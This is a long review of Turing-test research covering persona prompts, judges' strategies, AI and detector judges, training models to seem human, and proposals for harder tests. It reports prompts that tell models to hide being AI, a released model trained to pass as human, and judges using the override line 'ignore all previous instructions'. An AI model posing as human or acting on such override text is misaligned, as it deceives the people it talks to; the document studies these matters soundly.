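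The score could still rank conversations in a different setting, but its cut-off between person and machine did not carry over. In 146 conversations from a study of cancer communication, half of them with GPT-3.5 and half between people, a randomly chosen conversation between people scored higher than a randomly chosen one with GPT-3.5 about 91% of the time. But even the conversations between people had an average score of −1.66, which by the original formula means only a 16% chance that the witness is human.

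To create training data, eight language models produced 12,600 conversations between a doctor and a patient with an invented biography. GPT-5 scored them, and the researchers formed 7,175 pairs in which one conversation scored clearly higher than the other for the same patient. They used these pairs to train seven open models, ranging from one billion to 72 billion parameters. The training method, direct preference optimization, makes a model more likely to produce the higher-scoring conversation in each pair and less likely to produce the other. Scores rose for all seven models, with no clear link between a model's size and its gain.

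Hasan and colleagues tested whether people noticed by having 69 online participants play the doctor. Each participant chatted with two simulated patients side by side and chose the more human-like one. An uncertain choice earned partial credit, and a tie counted as half a win for each. Across 326 comparisons in total, a trained model with 14 billion parameters won 61.8% of its comparisons, its untrained version won 53.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini won 34.3%.

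These percentages are not comparable with the win rates in a three-party test, because no real person took part. They measure how often one chatbot seemed more human than another, and a model could beat its rivals and still lose most of its games against people. The eight-point gain over the untrained version is also modest, and it is based on only a little over 200 comparisons for each model.

Training on a score also had the side effect of making ratings for several traits, including brevity, cluster closely together. A model that is always brief may do well in any one conversation, but a judge who met it repeatedly could learn to recognise it.

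Hasan and colleagues released their best model to the public and concede that nothing directly prevents others from using the method to build deceptive systems.

### Who deserves the credit

If a model passes only with a carefully chosen prompt, critics can object that the prompt's author passed the test rather than the model. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the psychologist Gary Marcus complains that GPT-4.5 had to be "coached" into its character, a slangy introvert, which he compares with Eugene Goostman's character, a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy. He thinks both successes owe much to tricks that exploit people's readiness to see intelligence in human mannerisms.

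He adds that without the persona, ChatGPT did worse than ELIZA. This is true only of GPT-4o, and the difference was so small that it could easily be due to chance.

The comparison with Goostman is partly right, because both characters are young, casual and evasive, and a witness who says little gives the judge little to examine. But Goostman's age gave judges a reason to excuse the program's failings, whereas the 19-year-old persona mostly hides GPT-4.5's abilities.

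On balance, a good persona seems to need a capable model to play it, though the gap between models varies from test to test. The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 points and LLaMa's by 18. In the 2023 test, GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on all four prompts for which Jones and Bergen list results for both. In their 2024 study, however, the two models did about equally well with the same revised prompt.

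Jones and Bergen answer that every AI system needs instructions from someone. Weizenbaum wrote the rules that ELIZA followed, and a language model with no prompt would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. This refutes the idea that any instruction disqualifies a machine. But Marcus objects to how much help GPT-4.5 got, and the minimal prompt had already told the model to hide that it was an AI.

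Their other reply is that developers could train the same behaviour into a model, which would then need no prompt, and they cite *HAL* in support. Hasan and colleagues did make a model seem more human by training it, but they still gave it a persona in the test, so they did not show that training can replace one. The training also relied on human guidance, as a prompt does, since the score came from games played by people and a program that the researchers designed.

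Jones and Bergen also deny that superficial tricks could explain the whole result, because in a three-party test the machine has to seem more human than the real people it is up against. Competing against a person does raise the standard the machine must meet, but judges can still pick the witness whose style seems more human. More than a quarter of the reasons judges gave concerned style, which weakens their argument.

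Whether the model or the person who wrote its prompt deserves the credit for seeming human hardly matters to someone worried about being deceived online, because a fraudster can write a prompt or copy a published one, but it does matter for claims about what the model understands. The fairest test of those claims would let the model choose its own character, as Segersven and Henttonen largely did in Finland, and would also run the same model with a prompt written by people. The difference between the two scores would measure how much the human author contributed.

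## How judges tell people from machines

A casual, slangy persona fools judges partly because many of them go by style. Jones and Bergen sorted judges' questions in the five-minute games by strategy and their written explanations for their verdicts by type of reason, then calculated how often judges were right in the games where each strategy or reason appeared. A game could count under several types.

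### What judges ask

Judges made small talk in 61% of games, for instance about the witness's job or day, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19% they asked outright whether the witness was human, and in 13% they checked whether it was aware of its surroundings, such as the weather or the layout of the chat window. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

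Turing's sample questions about sums and chess belong to that smallest group. Jones and Bergen suggest that people stopped seeing such skills as signs of a human once computers excelled at them, and now expect machines to struggle with social and emotional life. If so, many judges were wrong about language models, since those who asked about the weather or human experiences tended to give the least accurate verdicts. Models have plenty to imitate on these subjects, because their training text is full of people describing what it is like to be in love or to feel the wind on their face.

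Judges were right most often when they wrote something strange, such as nonsense words or random keystrokes, or tried to override the model's instructions with a line like "ignore all previous instructions". Few judges tried either. Jones and Bergen point out that these messages may work by pushing a model outside the conversations it handles well, but that the judges who thought of them may also just have been better judges. An experimenter could test this by telling a random half of the judges to use such messages. Even if the messages do work, a persona prompt can prepare the model for them once they are well known.

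The students asked more questions about logic and maths than the online workers, who more often asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo. But this doesn't explain why the students caught more machines, because they were more accurate than the workers with every strategy but one.

Judges also test for weaknesses that a machine no longer has. According to AI21 Labs, players in the 2023 game "Human or Not?" asked about recent events, such as President Biden's latest speech. But most of the bots had internet access and knew some of the news. Other players asked about the meaning of life, belief in God or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

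### The reasons judges give

In Jones and Bergen's games, 27% of the reasons judges gave for their verdicts concerned linguistic style, the most common category. Judges mentioned a typo, for example, or wording that sounded human. Another 23% concerned the flow of the conversation, such as whether a witness kept avoiding questions. Many judges reported only a gut feeling.

Judges were most accurate when they considered how directly a witness answered questions, for instance noticing that it always asked a question back, and when they took a gap in knowledge as a sign that the witness was human.

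Style can lead a judge to mistake a machine for a person or a person for a machine. *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) reports two verdicts that students gave with complete confidence. One student took GPT-4o for a person because it used texting abbreviations such as "hbu" and "prob". The other took a real person for a machine because the replies seemed robotic and the student thought nobody brings chips and guacamole to a Friendsgiving dinner.

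### What misled the Finnish judges

Segersven and Henttonen had judges explain their choice after every question, and used these explanations to classify all 178 rounds by the main reason for the verdict. The table gives the identification ratio for each reason (guessing would give 0).

| Ground for the verdict | Share of rounds | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories, feelings and tastes | 41% | 0.14 |
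| Language, such as slang, grammar and typos | 33% | −0.35 |
| Known or presumed abilities and limits of AI | 14% | 0.29 |
| Access to the physical world | 8% | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 5% | −0.11 |

The two researchers coded the rounds separately and disagreed about 39% of them, which they settled by discussion, so the categories are somewhat blurred. The highest ratio, 0.29, is based on only 24 rounds and falls just short of statistical significance. The evidence that relying on language hurt judges' accuracy is much clearer.

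Half the judges first considered the witnesses' language. Sixteen of them, in 23 rounds, gave colloquial Finnish as their reason for judging a witness human, and they were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. In one such round the judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One answer was to worry less about what other people think, and the other was to start exercising earlier and to buy Bitcoin on turning 18. The judge took the first, vaguer answer to be the human's because it lacked a comma and contained a spoken verb form.

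That mistaken belief explains why the judges did slightly worse than guessing, but without it they would still have done only a little better than guessing. Excluding those 23 rounds, they were right in 64 of the 119 verdicts they reached (54%), compared with 49% with them included.

In imitation games between people, by contrast, language has consistently been the best guide, because a person who pretends to belong to a group tends to get its way of speaking slightly wrong, and members notice. Against ChatGPT 5.2, judging by language led to the wrong witness. The judges' confidence was also a poor guide. Judges did better than chance in rounds where they looked for signs of a personal self, but those who had done so at least once were less sure of their final verdict.

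### The judge's picture of a human and of an AI

A judge cannot directly observe whether a witness is human. Jones and Bergen argue that judges instead compare the messages with their ideas of how people and AI systems write. A witness can therefore seem human by writing as judges expect a person to, as GPT-4.5 did with its persona, or by writing in ways they don't expect from an AI system, as ELIZA did when it was rude.

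If this account is right, a machine's score can change even when the machine doesn't, because the score depends on what judges believe about AI. Someone who knows chatbots only as polite and long-winded will take a rude or terse witness for a person. As more people learn that a model can write in any style on request, judges should become less likely to make that inference.

Zhao and colleagues found evidence that people's ideas about AI have not kept up with the models. In addition to using the GPT-4 judge described earlier, they showed 3,824 people one pair of story answers each, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4 or GPT-5. Nobody had told the models to imitate a person. Half the human judges had to pick the person's answer, and the other half had to pick the AI's.

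GPT-4 was recognizable mainly because it wrote longer answers than people did, and judges correctly took length as a sign of a machine. GPT-5's answers were not reliably longer than people's. They had denser punctuation and fewer typos, but judges made little use of these differences and still gave considerable weight to length.

On the researchers' scale, 0 means guessing, and with four verdicts on each pair in each order, a perfect judge would score about 2.6. People scored 1.36 at finding GPT-4's answers and 0.77 at finding GPT-5's. When they had to find the person's answer instead, they scored 1.10 with GPT-4 and 0.27 with GPT-5. Scores fell from GPT-4 to GPT-5 partly because the text had become more like people's and partly because of the judges. A simple statistical model using twelve features of the text, including length, punctuation and typos, could still separate GPT-5's answers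 from people's 93% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-4's.

Judges did much better when asked to find the AI's answer than when asked to find the human's, which is odd because identifying one of two answers also identifies the other. Perhaps people have a clearer idea of how an AI writes than of how people write, and the instruction to look for the AI brings it to mind. Judges in the standard three-party test are asked to find the human, so that wording may understate how well they can tell people from machines. But Zhao and colleagues used written answers rather than conversations, so the effect might not appear in a live test.

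People can also quickly revise their idea of how a machine writes. In a 2024 experiment, described below, students judged 50 transcripts without learning which verdicts were right. Many said afterwards that they had started by looking for formal or very correct writing and ended up looking for forced slang and excessive informality. A machine posing as a slangy teenager would presumably do worse against judges who had made that change, and so would a real teenager who writes the same way.

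### Reading a conversation someone else had

Turing valued live questioning because a judge can follow up on a suspicious answer. Someone reading the transcript can't choose the questions or see how long the witness took to reply. Comparing the accuracy of live judges and transcript readers shows how much use judges make of their advantage.

Early evidence suggested that judges who question a witness live do much better than people who only read the transcript. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) took 500 transcripts from Jones and Bergen's 2023 web test, half of them with a human witness, and gave each of 109 students a random 50 to read. The live judges had been right 64.8% of the time, and the readers were right 48.6% of the time. The readers judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human in 78% of cases, and the real people in 58%. But the live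 judges were volunteers from social media and the readers were psychology undergraduates, so differences between the groups may explain the gap.

*Judging the Judges* repeated the comparison with live judges and transcript readers from the same pool of students. In the live games, 111 students each judged some rounds and served as the human witness in others. The machines were ELIZA and GPT-4o, the latter under nine different prompts. Over the same period, 50 students read 50 transcripts each. The live judges were right 64% of the time and the readers 60%, a difference that could be due to chance.

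Live judges and readers were about equally good at recognising real people, at 71% and 73%. Live judges were better at identifying machines, at 60% against 53%. Readers judged GPT-4o with its most successful persona to be human 84% of the time, a higher rate than for real people, but they recognised ELIZA as a machine 88% of the time.

Rathi and colleagues offer two explanations for the small benefit of live questioning. Judges may not know which questions would expose a machine, or the models may be good enough to withstand those questions. The questions judges ask support the first explanation, at least in part. If most of them are small talk, the judge who asks them learns no more from the answers than someone who reads them later. The experiment therefore shows that lay judges gain little from asking their own questions, but not how much a skilled judge would gain.

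The readers also disagreed with the live judge's verdict in 32% of cases, and often with each other, so judges evidently weigh the same messages differently.

### Group discussions

People often meet AI-written messages in group discussions. *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) showed people pairs of discussions under the same Reddit post, one real and one generated by a language model with the same number of comments, and asked which was real. The 203 people who passed the attention checks gave 1,205 verdicts, of which 61% were correct. They were right 66% of the time when GPT-4o wrote the imitation and 56% when Llama 3 70B did. The researchers told the models only to behave like Reddit users and gave them no personas.

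The researchers expected longer discussions to be easier to judge, but length made no reliable difference overall. Accuracy was highest at eight comments and fell close to chance at sixteen, perhaps because readers lost concentration. Only the eight-comment result was statistically significant, so the pattern is tentative.

To learn which clues work, Bouleimen and colleagues analysed the explanations of the 58 people who got at least 80% of their pairs right. More than four in five explanations mentioned style, usually a lack of sarcasm, irony or humour, and about half mentioned content, such as everyone agreeing with everyone else. Some of these people complained that the AI's comments were too long, although the researchers had told the models to match the word counts of the real comments. The researchers suspect that the models fit less information into the same number of words.

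The 58 people who gave these explanations may mostly have been lucky. Each person judged about six pairs. If all 203 had had the same 61% chance of being right each time, about 50 of them would have got at least five out of six. So there is little sign that the 58 were more skilled than the rest, and their explanations may describe what people in general notice rather than what good judges notice.

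Di Maio and colleagues found cruder clues in the Turing Hotel, where people and language models chatted in rooms of four and judged one another. People wrote about five words per message, and the models wrote more than three times as many. People made spelling mistakes about twice as often as the models, and in most rooms the models sent 60% to 95% of the messages.

Di Maio and colleagues report an accuracy of 72% for people and 47% for the models. They describe an answer as correct only if it named every human in the room and nobody else, which guessing would achieve one time in eight. But only half of the participants whom people labelled human were human, which is hard to reconcile with 72% accuracy on such a strict count. If the 72% instead refers to individual labels, a judge who called every participant a machine would have scored the same, so the figure is weak evidence that people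 could detect the models at all.

### Language models as judges

The models in the Turing Hotel called too many participants human, and other models have done the same. When GPT-4o judged the transcripts in *Judging the Judges*, it called 81% of the witnesses human. It recognised 92% of the real people but only 25% of the machines, and was right 49% of the time overall.

Older models made a different mistake. On the 500 transcripts from the web test, GPT-4 was right 36% of the time and GPT-3.5 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Both recognised ELIZA every time, but GPT-4 called real people human in only 35% of cases and the best GPT-4 witness, another copy of itself, human in 71%. When Rathi and colleagues showed it 50 transcripts in a row and let it see its earlier verdicts, its accuracy rose to 58%, a score that guessing would match or beat about one time in six.

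The problem seems to persist. An October 2026 news report, *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026), describes a study in which seven chatbots identified only three AI participants across 98 tests. That count is weak evidence about the chatbots' skill unless we also know how often they recognised real people, because a judge who calls almost everyone human will catch almost no machines.

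Other recent results are much better. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave programs 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, the same pairs that Hasan and colleagues used to build their score for human-likeness. In each pair, a judge had talked to a person and a machine, and the program had to pick the transcript with the person. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 76%, but GPT-4 was right only 48% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 40%.

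The persona prompt misled the best models as well as the people:

| Judge | All pairs | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Original human judges | 55% | 69% | 40% |

Both models almost always identified a machine that had no persona. When the machine had a persona, they beat guessing by only eight or nine percentage points, though human judges did worse than guessing. Hager and colleagues add that the best judges are newer than the machines they were judging, so their training data may have included text from those machines. These judges might do less well against machines as new as they are.

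GPT-5 was far better than the human judges at telling AI from human writing in the answers collected by Zhao and colleagues, even though it had written half of the answers itself. It scored 2.09 at finding the AI's answer and 2.01 at finding the person's. Its explanations were less reliable. It usually named features that did influence its verdicts, but it was wrong about whether some of them made it choose AI or human. For example, it listed detail as a sign of AI but tended to judge detailed answers as human. The human judges' explanations matched their choices more closely.

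This is a reason to be cautious about using a model's explanations to teach people what to look for. Another is that Hasan and colleagues found negative weights for some of GPT-5's supposed signs of a human.

### Programs that measure predictability

The best judge in *Inverse Turing Bench* was GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It was right in 89% of pairs when given only the witnesses' messages and in 86% when given the whole conversations.

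Detectors of this kind use their own language model to estimate how probable the words of a passage are, without looking for meaning. A language model chooses each next word according to how probable it considers the options, so its text tends to be more predictable than a person's. Some detectors also make small changes to the wording and measure how far the probability falls, because a model's own wording tends to be more probable than slight variations of it.

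The persona prompt had little effect on GPTZero. It can make a model write in lower case and use slang, but apparently doesn't remove the statistical pattern in the model's word choice. GPTZero identified ELIZA as a machine only 59% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did so every time. ELIZA's hand-written templates lack the pattern that GPTZero measures, although anyone who reads them for meaning will notice that something is wrong.

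Some detectors don't work on chat. DetectGPT, an older program that also measures predictability, was right 46% of the time on the same pairs. In 2024, Rathi and colleagues got 69% with a method that changes a text's wording and measures how far its probability falls, but they chose the cut-off that worked best on the transcripts they were testing.

GPTZero also did better when it could compare two witnesses. It classified 77% of single conversations correctly, 12 points less than for pairs. This fits Jones and Bergen's argument that a side-by-side comparison makes the test harder for a machine to pass.

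The 557 pairs therefore contain a difference between people and machines that a program detects about nine times in ten and lay judges barely detect at all. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, the human judges failed to extract available information. The original judges' low accuracy is evidence about how lay judges perform in short games, and much weaker evidence that the messages were alike.

### Experience, expertise and training

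Jones and Bergen found that participants' self-reported knowledge of language models, chatbot use and age did not consistently predict how accurately they judged. Rathi and colleagues also found no effect of knowledge or experience among their transcript readers. Jones and Bergen's students had some sense of how well they had done as judges, but their online workers did not.

Zhao and colleagues' study is a partial exception. When judges had to find GPT-5's answer, the more frequent chatbot users did better, and they relied on punctuation and typos rather than length. Frequent use made no difference when the AI was GPT-4, or when the judges had to find the person's answer.

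These findings may be compatible. GPT-5 answered in its ordinary style, which frequent users see every day. Jones and Bergen's most successful machines were prompted to write in someone else's style, so familiarity with their ordinary style would have helped little. Self-reported use is also a rough measure of skill, since someone may talk to a chatbot daily without ever having to decide whether a person or a program wrote something.

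Judges' accuracy rose with practice over the 50 transcripts in the 2024 study but not in the replication. None of these judges learned after each verdict whether it was right, so they had no way to tell good clues from bad ones. This makes both studies a poor test of whether training helps.

The evidence for skilled detection comes mostly from longer, edited text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, note that studies have shown AI experts can recognise text written by language models. They tested four automatic detectors on a large collection of human and AI-written texts. The best, Pangram, almost never labelled human text as AI or AI text as human. It stayed largely accurate on passages of fewer than 50 words and on text that another program had reworded to escape detection, while the other detectors became less reliable.

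A person who can spot an AI-written article may not be able to spot a machine in a chat. An article gives a reader hundreds of words, usually in the model's ordinary style. A machine in a five-minute game typically sends about four short messages, and its prompt may tell it to be brief, make mistakes and avoid the habits that experts recognise. Experts would probably do worse against a disguised machine, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it was the judge. It seems to recognise an undisguised model's writing very well, but its accuracy fell from 96% to 59% when the machine had a persona.

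A human expert would probably be good at spotting an undisguised chatbot but much worse at spotting one with a good persona, at least at first. The expert would have the advantage of asking the questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 could only read what a lay judge had asked. Someone who knew how models work could send nonsense, try to override the prompt or ask about things a model would have to pretend not to know, and could learn from feedback which of these worked.

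Jones and Bergen suggest testing experts in AI or psychology as judges, offering incentives, and letting judges practise with feedback. An experiment on training would not need to be large. If training raised judges' accuracy from 50% to 65%, about 170 games each with trained and untrained judges would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

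## Proposals for harder tests

Besides training judges, experimenters can make the test stricter by giving them more time, letting them use software or a channel that carries more than typed text, paying them for correct verdicts, or choosing judges who know the person the machine imitates. Each idea has at least one concrete proposal, and researchers have already tried several.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor wager

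In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would have passed the Turing test by 2029. Under the terms of *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins, and to Kurzweil's foundation if Kurzweil wins. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the procedure. A committee of three, one for each bettor and a third chosen by those two, picks three judges and three human witnesses whom the judges don't know personally or by reputation. Each judge exchanges instant messages with all four witnesses, three people and one computer, for two hours each. That comes to eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all, whereas Jones and Bergen's longest games lasted fifteen minutes. The people try to seem as human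 as they can, and both they and the computer may lie, for example by inventing a life story.

The computer must meet two conditions. Each judge calls every witness human or machine, and at least two of the three judges must call the computer human. Each judge also ranks the four witnesses from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people. For example, if the judges rank the computer 1, 3 and 4, its median is 3. A median of 3 always meets the second condition, because only one person can have a median of 4.

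*Why I Think I Will Win* (Kapor, 2002) argues that computers lack the bodies, senses, feelings and awareness that shape everything people talk about. A judge may ask about anything in human experience, so a computer without such experience could not fool "a smart judge bent on exposing it". Kapor also doubted that a machine could make up for this by reading, because he thought most knowledge of physical and emotional life is tacit, meaning that people have it without ever putting it into words.

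Kurzweil replied in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (Kurzweil, 2002) that machines would have bodies too, real or virtual, and could learn by dealing with people directly. He expected engineers to work out how the brain handles emotion and reproduce it. Since the test measures performance, he thought a machine would need only the observable side of consciousness, such as the ability to reflect on itself. He conceded that a machine has a different history from a person, and that an invented past is harder to defend than a real one. He concluded that a machine would have to be more intelligent than a person to pass. He bet that it would be, because he believed the power of information technology was doubling every year.

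Kurzweil expected engineers to succeed by copying the brain, but language models learned mainly from text, the route Kapor dismissed. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, the judges who asked about human experiences were among the least accurate. But Kapor's main claim is about a determined judge, who would have two hours with the computer under the wager, and no published game comes close to testing that claim.

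### Three judges are too few

Two hours of questioning gives a judge plenty of evidence, but three judges produce only three verdicts on the computer. Suppose that each judge independently has a 70% chance of catching it, which is well above chance. The computer will still fool at least two judges, and so meet the first condition, in about 22% of trials.

The ranking condition makes a lucky pass less likely. Suppose that each judge calls exactly one witness a machine, ranks that witness last and orders the other three at random. A computer that each judge has a 70% chance of catching would then meet both conditions in about 12% of trials. But a computer that the judges could not tell from the people would meet them in only 56% of trials, because the ranking condition roughly requires it to finish in the top half of the four witnesses.

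Kurzweil called for at least three trials in each session, which means at least 72 hours of interviews, but did not specify how many of them the computer has to pass. The choice would make a large difference:

| Passes required | Computer that each judge catches 70% of the time | Computer that judges cannot tell from people |
|---|---|---|
| One trial only | 12% | 56% |
| At least one of three trials | 33% | 92% |
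| At least two of three trials | 4% | 59% |
| All three trials | 0.2% | 18% |

If one pass in three is enough, Kurzweil wins the bet a third of the time with a computer that judges usually catch. If the committee requires two, a perfect imitation still fails in about four sessions out of ten. More judges would help with both problems. The two men can change the rules if they find them unfair, unworkable, inconsistent or contrary to Turing's intent, so they could still add judges.

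The computer may also get more than one session. Kurzweil or any committee member can call for a session before the final one in 2029 by raising the money, though the Long Now Foundation need not run more than two of these early sessions. Each extra session gives a weak imitation another chance to pass by luck.

The wager gives judges far more time than other tests do, but Kurzweil's definition of a human could also limit their tools. The definition excludes anyone whose intelligence a machine has enhanced, and gives using an external computer as an example. Because the judges must be human in this sense, a literal reading would stop them from using software such as the detector GPTZero.

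Nobody appears to have called a session by early December 2026. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), written after the announcement about Eugene Goostman, reports that Kurzweil did not consider the program's result a pass and expected a long period of dubious claims. On Manifold, a play-money prediction site, one trader in the discussion of *AGI When?* argues that nobody will ever train an AI to lie as much as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose under the bet's literal terms. Models already pose as human when prompted to, and Hasan and colleagues trained models to seem more human. But keeping up an invented life for two hours with each of three suspicious judges is much harder than doing so for a few messages.

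The latest available forecasts for the wager, from late 2025, differed sharply. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 525 forecasters put the chance that a computer would pass at 85%, in response to Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. Traders on Manifold put it at 52%, in a list of related questions on *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*.

### A long, informed, adversarial test

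Kurzweil left the choice of judges to the committee's discretion, so they could turn out to be people who know little about AI. The criteria for another Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), are more specific about the people involved. They define the three adjectives as follows:

- In a long test, the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours.
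- In an informed test, every judge and every human witness has an expert understanding of current AI systems and of how they fail.
- In an adversarial test, the judges do their best to unmask the AI and the human witnesses do their best to show that they are human.

Requiring expert human witnesses matters as much as requiring expert judges. In most experiments the human witness is a student or an online worker who does not know what would distinguish a person from a language model. An expert witness could give the kinds of answers that models struggle to produce, and an expert judge would recognize their significance. The test may use any medium that allows natural language, including speech.

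The conditions are demanding, but the pass mark is low. An AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human witnesses. With five human witnesses, half the judges need only rate it as more human than one of them. If each judge named the one witness out of six who seemed most likely to be the machine, the AI would pass even if half the judges named it, which is three times the 17% expected from guessing.

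The criteria also set no minimum number of judges. If each judge has a 70% chance of correctly identifying the AI, the AI will pass 35% of the time with four judges, but only about 5% of the time with twenty. The question resolves on the first credible report of a pass, so a developer could run several small tests and publish one that its AI passed by chance, unless the site's administrators used their power to rule that the test was badly designed.

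In October 2025 the 175 forecasters on this question gave a median date of 10 May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. The early end of that range has passed, and nobody seems to have published such a test. Experts are expensive, and if ten judges each had a two-hour conversation with each of six witnesses, the judging alone would take 120 hours.

### Longer tests with fewer human hours

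In *X-TURING*, Wu, Wu and Zhao (2024) tried to make long tests practical by having the language model write most of the conversation. They gave the model 100 turns of a real person's chat history and told it to copy that person's style. For the longest test, the model then wrote 100 turns of an imaginary conversation between that person and somebody else. After that, it chatted with a real person for ten turns. Judges compared those ten turns with a conversation on the same topic between two people and tried to pick the one that involved a machine.

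The researchers also let people send several messages in a row, as they do on a phone, in about half the topics. A total of 236 volunteers judged the conversations, and the pass rate is the share of their verdicts that were wrong:

| Model | 3 turns | 10 turns | 110 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% | 39% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 52% | 32% | 7% |
| Qwen-110B | 45% | 23% | 1% |

The judges read only the last ten turns in both the 10-turn and 110-turn tests, so the fall between them doesn't show that longer conversations expose machines. The model had changed, because it had spent 100 turns imitating its own imitation and had drifted from the original. Its messages grew longer, for instance. X-Turing doesn't test a real conversation of 110 turns, in which the other person's messages might slow this drift but the judge could also search the whole exchange for contradictions.

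The drop from 3 turns to 10 is better evidence, since the model wrote no imaginary dialogue in either test and the judges did see more of the conversation. In the live phone-app test by Zhang and colleagues, judges also got better at identifying the machine, Llama 3 70B, as the number of exchanges rose, up to a maximum of eight. All these models are now old, and time had a much smaller effect, if any, in the fifteen-minute games that Jones and Bergen ran with newer ones.

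### Beyond typed text

Turing liked the typed channel because it kept a person's physical abilities out of the contest. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad included them in his Total Turing Test, in which the machine would have to be a robot that matched a person in everything a person can do, including seeing, moving about and handling objects. The judge could hand the witness an unfamiliar tool and watch what happened. Harnad reasoned that people credit one another with minds based on everything they do, of which conversation is only a part. Kapor thought that the lack of a body would show even in typed answers, whereas Harnad's test would examine physical abilities directly.

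Loebner's unclaimed $100,000 prize went part of the way towards this. Researchers have since tested single abilities separately.

The largest such project is *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October. The team collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. In each test, the judge saw one answer or one conversation and decided whether it came from a human or an AI. Half of the answers came from people. The table gives the results from the team's September 2025 preprint, averaged over all the AI systems.

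| Task | Human answers judged human | AI answers judged AI | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a caption for an image | 67% | 46% | 57% |
| Giving a word associated with another word | 58% | 47% | 53% |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% |
| Naming the main colour of an image | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| Naming three things in an image | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| Eye movements while looking at an image | 63% | 50% | 57% |

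Accuracy was low in every task, but not always for the same reason. A single associated word gives even a good judge very little information. In the eye-movement task, the judges may not have known what human eye movements look like. They were right only half the time when the researchers laid recorded eye movements over the wrong image, although they noticed absurd patterns, such as a gaze that never moved from one random point, 82% of the time. A system may therefore pass this test with eye movements that are far from human in ways a specialist could measure.

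None of the six tasks lets the judge ask a question, so even together they are not equivalent to Harnad's test. In that test, the judge could test two abilities together by asking a witness to pick up an object and describe how it feels.

The project also found that a system that does a task better doesn't always seem more human. One captioning system, GIT, scored higher than another, BLIP, on a standard measure of caption quality, but judges more often took BLIP's captions for a person's. GPT-4 described one picture accurately but left out what made it striking, which people did mention. Some proposals for new tests keep Turing's name but drop imitation. In The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" to establish whether AI has reached artificial general intelligence. A policy article in *Science*, which CHIA's *Beyond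 the Turing Test* (2026) summarises, argues that evaluators should stop asking whether an AI system can imitate, match or replace a human.

### Speech and video

In a spoken test, the judge can assess rhythm, emphasis, breathing and hesitation as well as words. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, tested nine speech-to-speech systems, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude from 2024 and 2025. Twenty-eight people from ten countries and regions each recorded conversations with the systems in a studio, most lasting 20 to 60 seconds. To discourage the systems from acting as assistants, some speakers opened with an opinion, while others first gave the system a role, such as the speaker's mother discussing an exam result.

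The researchers then put the recordings into an online game alongside conversations between two people. The 397 players gave 2,968 verdicts on whether the second speaker was a human or a machine. They judged the nine systems human 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system, and real people human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

These scores are far below the 54% judged-human rate that GPT-4 achieved in a typed two-party test, and close to what ELIZA managed in typing. The speech systems scored this low even though the researchers had removed several clues. They discarded recordings in which a system admitted to being an AI, left out many human conversations in which speakers interrupted each other (most of the systems could not do that), and evened out the pauses between turns. The players also could not ask questions.

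To find out what gave the systems away, Li and colleagues had people rate the recordings on 18 features. The systems came close to human level at remembering what had been said, keeping to the logic of the conversation and pronouncing words correctly. But their rhythm and intonation were mechanical, they rarely used fillers like "um" or audible breaths, and they expressed emotion poorly. The team also had text-to-speech programs read scripts based on real conversations. Even with these scripts, players judged the voices human less often than real people, though more often than most of the nine systems.

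Speech systems have had more than a year to improve since those recordings. In October 2026, Marquez reported in *Tenemos un nuevo modelo capaz de pasar el test de Turing* that a new model can, according to its developers, pass the test on video. There, a machine must also immediately produce facial expressions and gestures that fit what the other person has just said. In a typed game, a program can take several seconds to compose each reply, but a ten-second pause on a video call would be suspicious.

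### Experts, feedback and software

The speech and vision tests also give some evidence about which judges do best. Among Li and colleagues' players, those who said they knew AI best were right 78.8% of the time, and those who said they knew it least were right 64.2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues gave their language tasks to 33 AI experts, who were better than other judges at recognising AI answers but no better at recognising human ones. This seems consistent with what Zhao and colleagues found about frequent chatbot users and GPT-5.

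Zhang and colleagues trained judges by telling them after each verdict whether they were right, then tested them without this feedback. Accuracy rose slightly on each task, but none of the gains was statistically significant. The training was short, though, and the answers came from many different AI systems, so learning to spot one system might not have helped judges spot the others.

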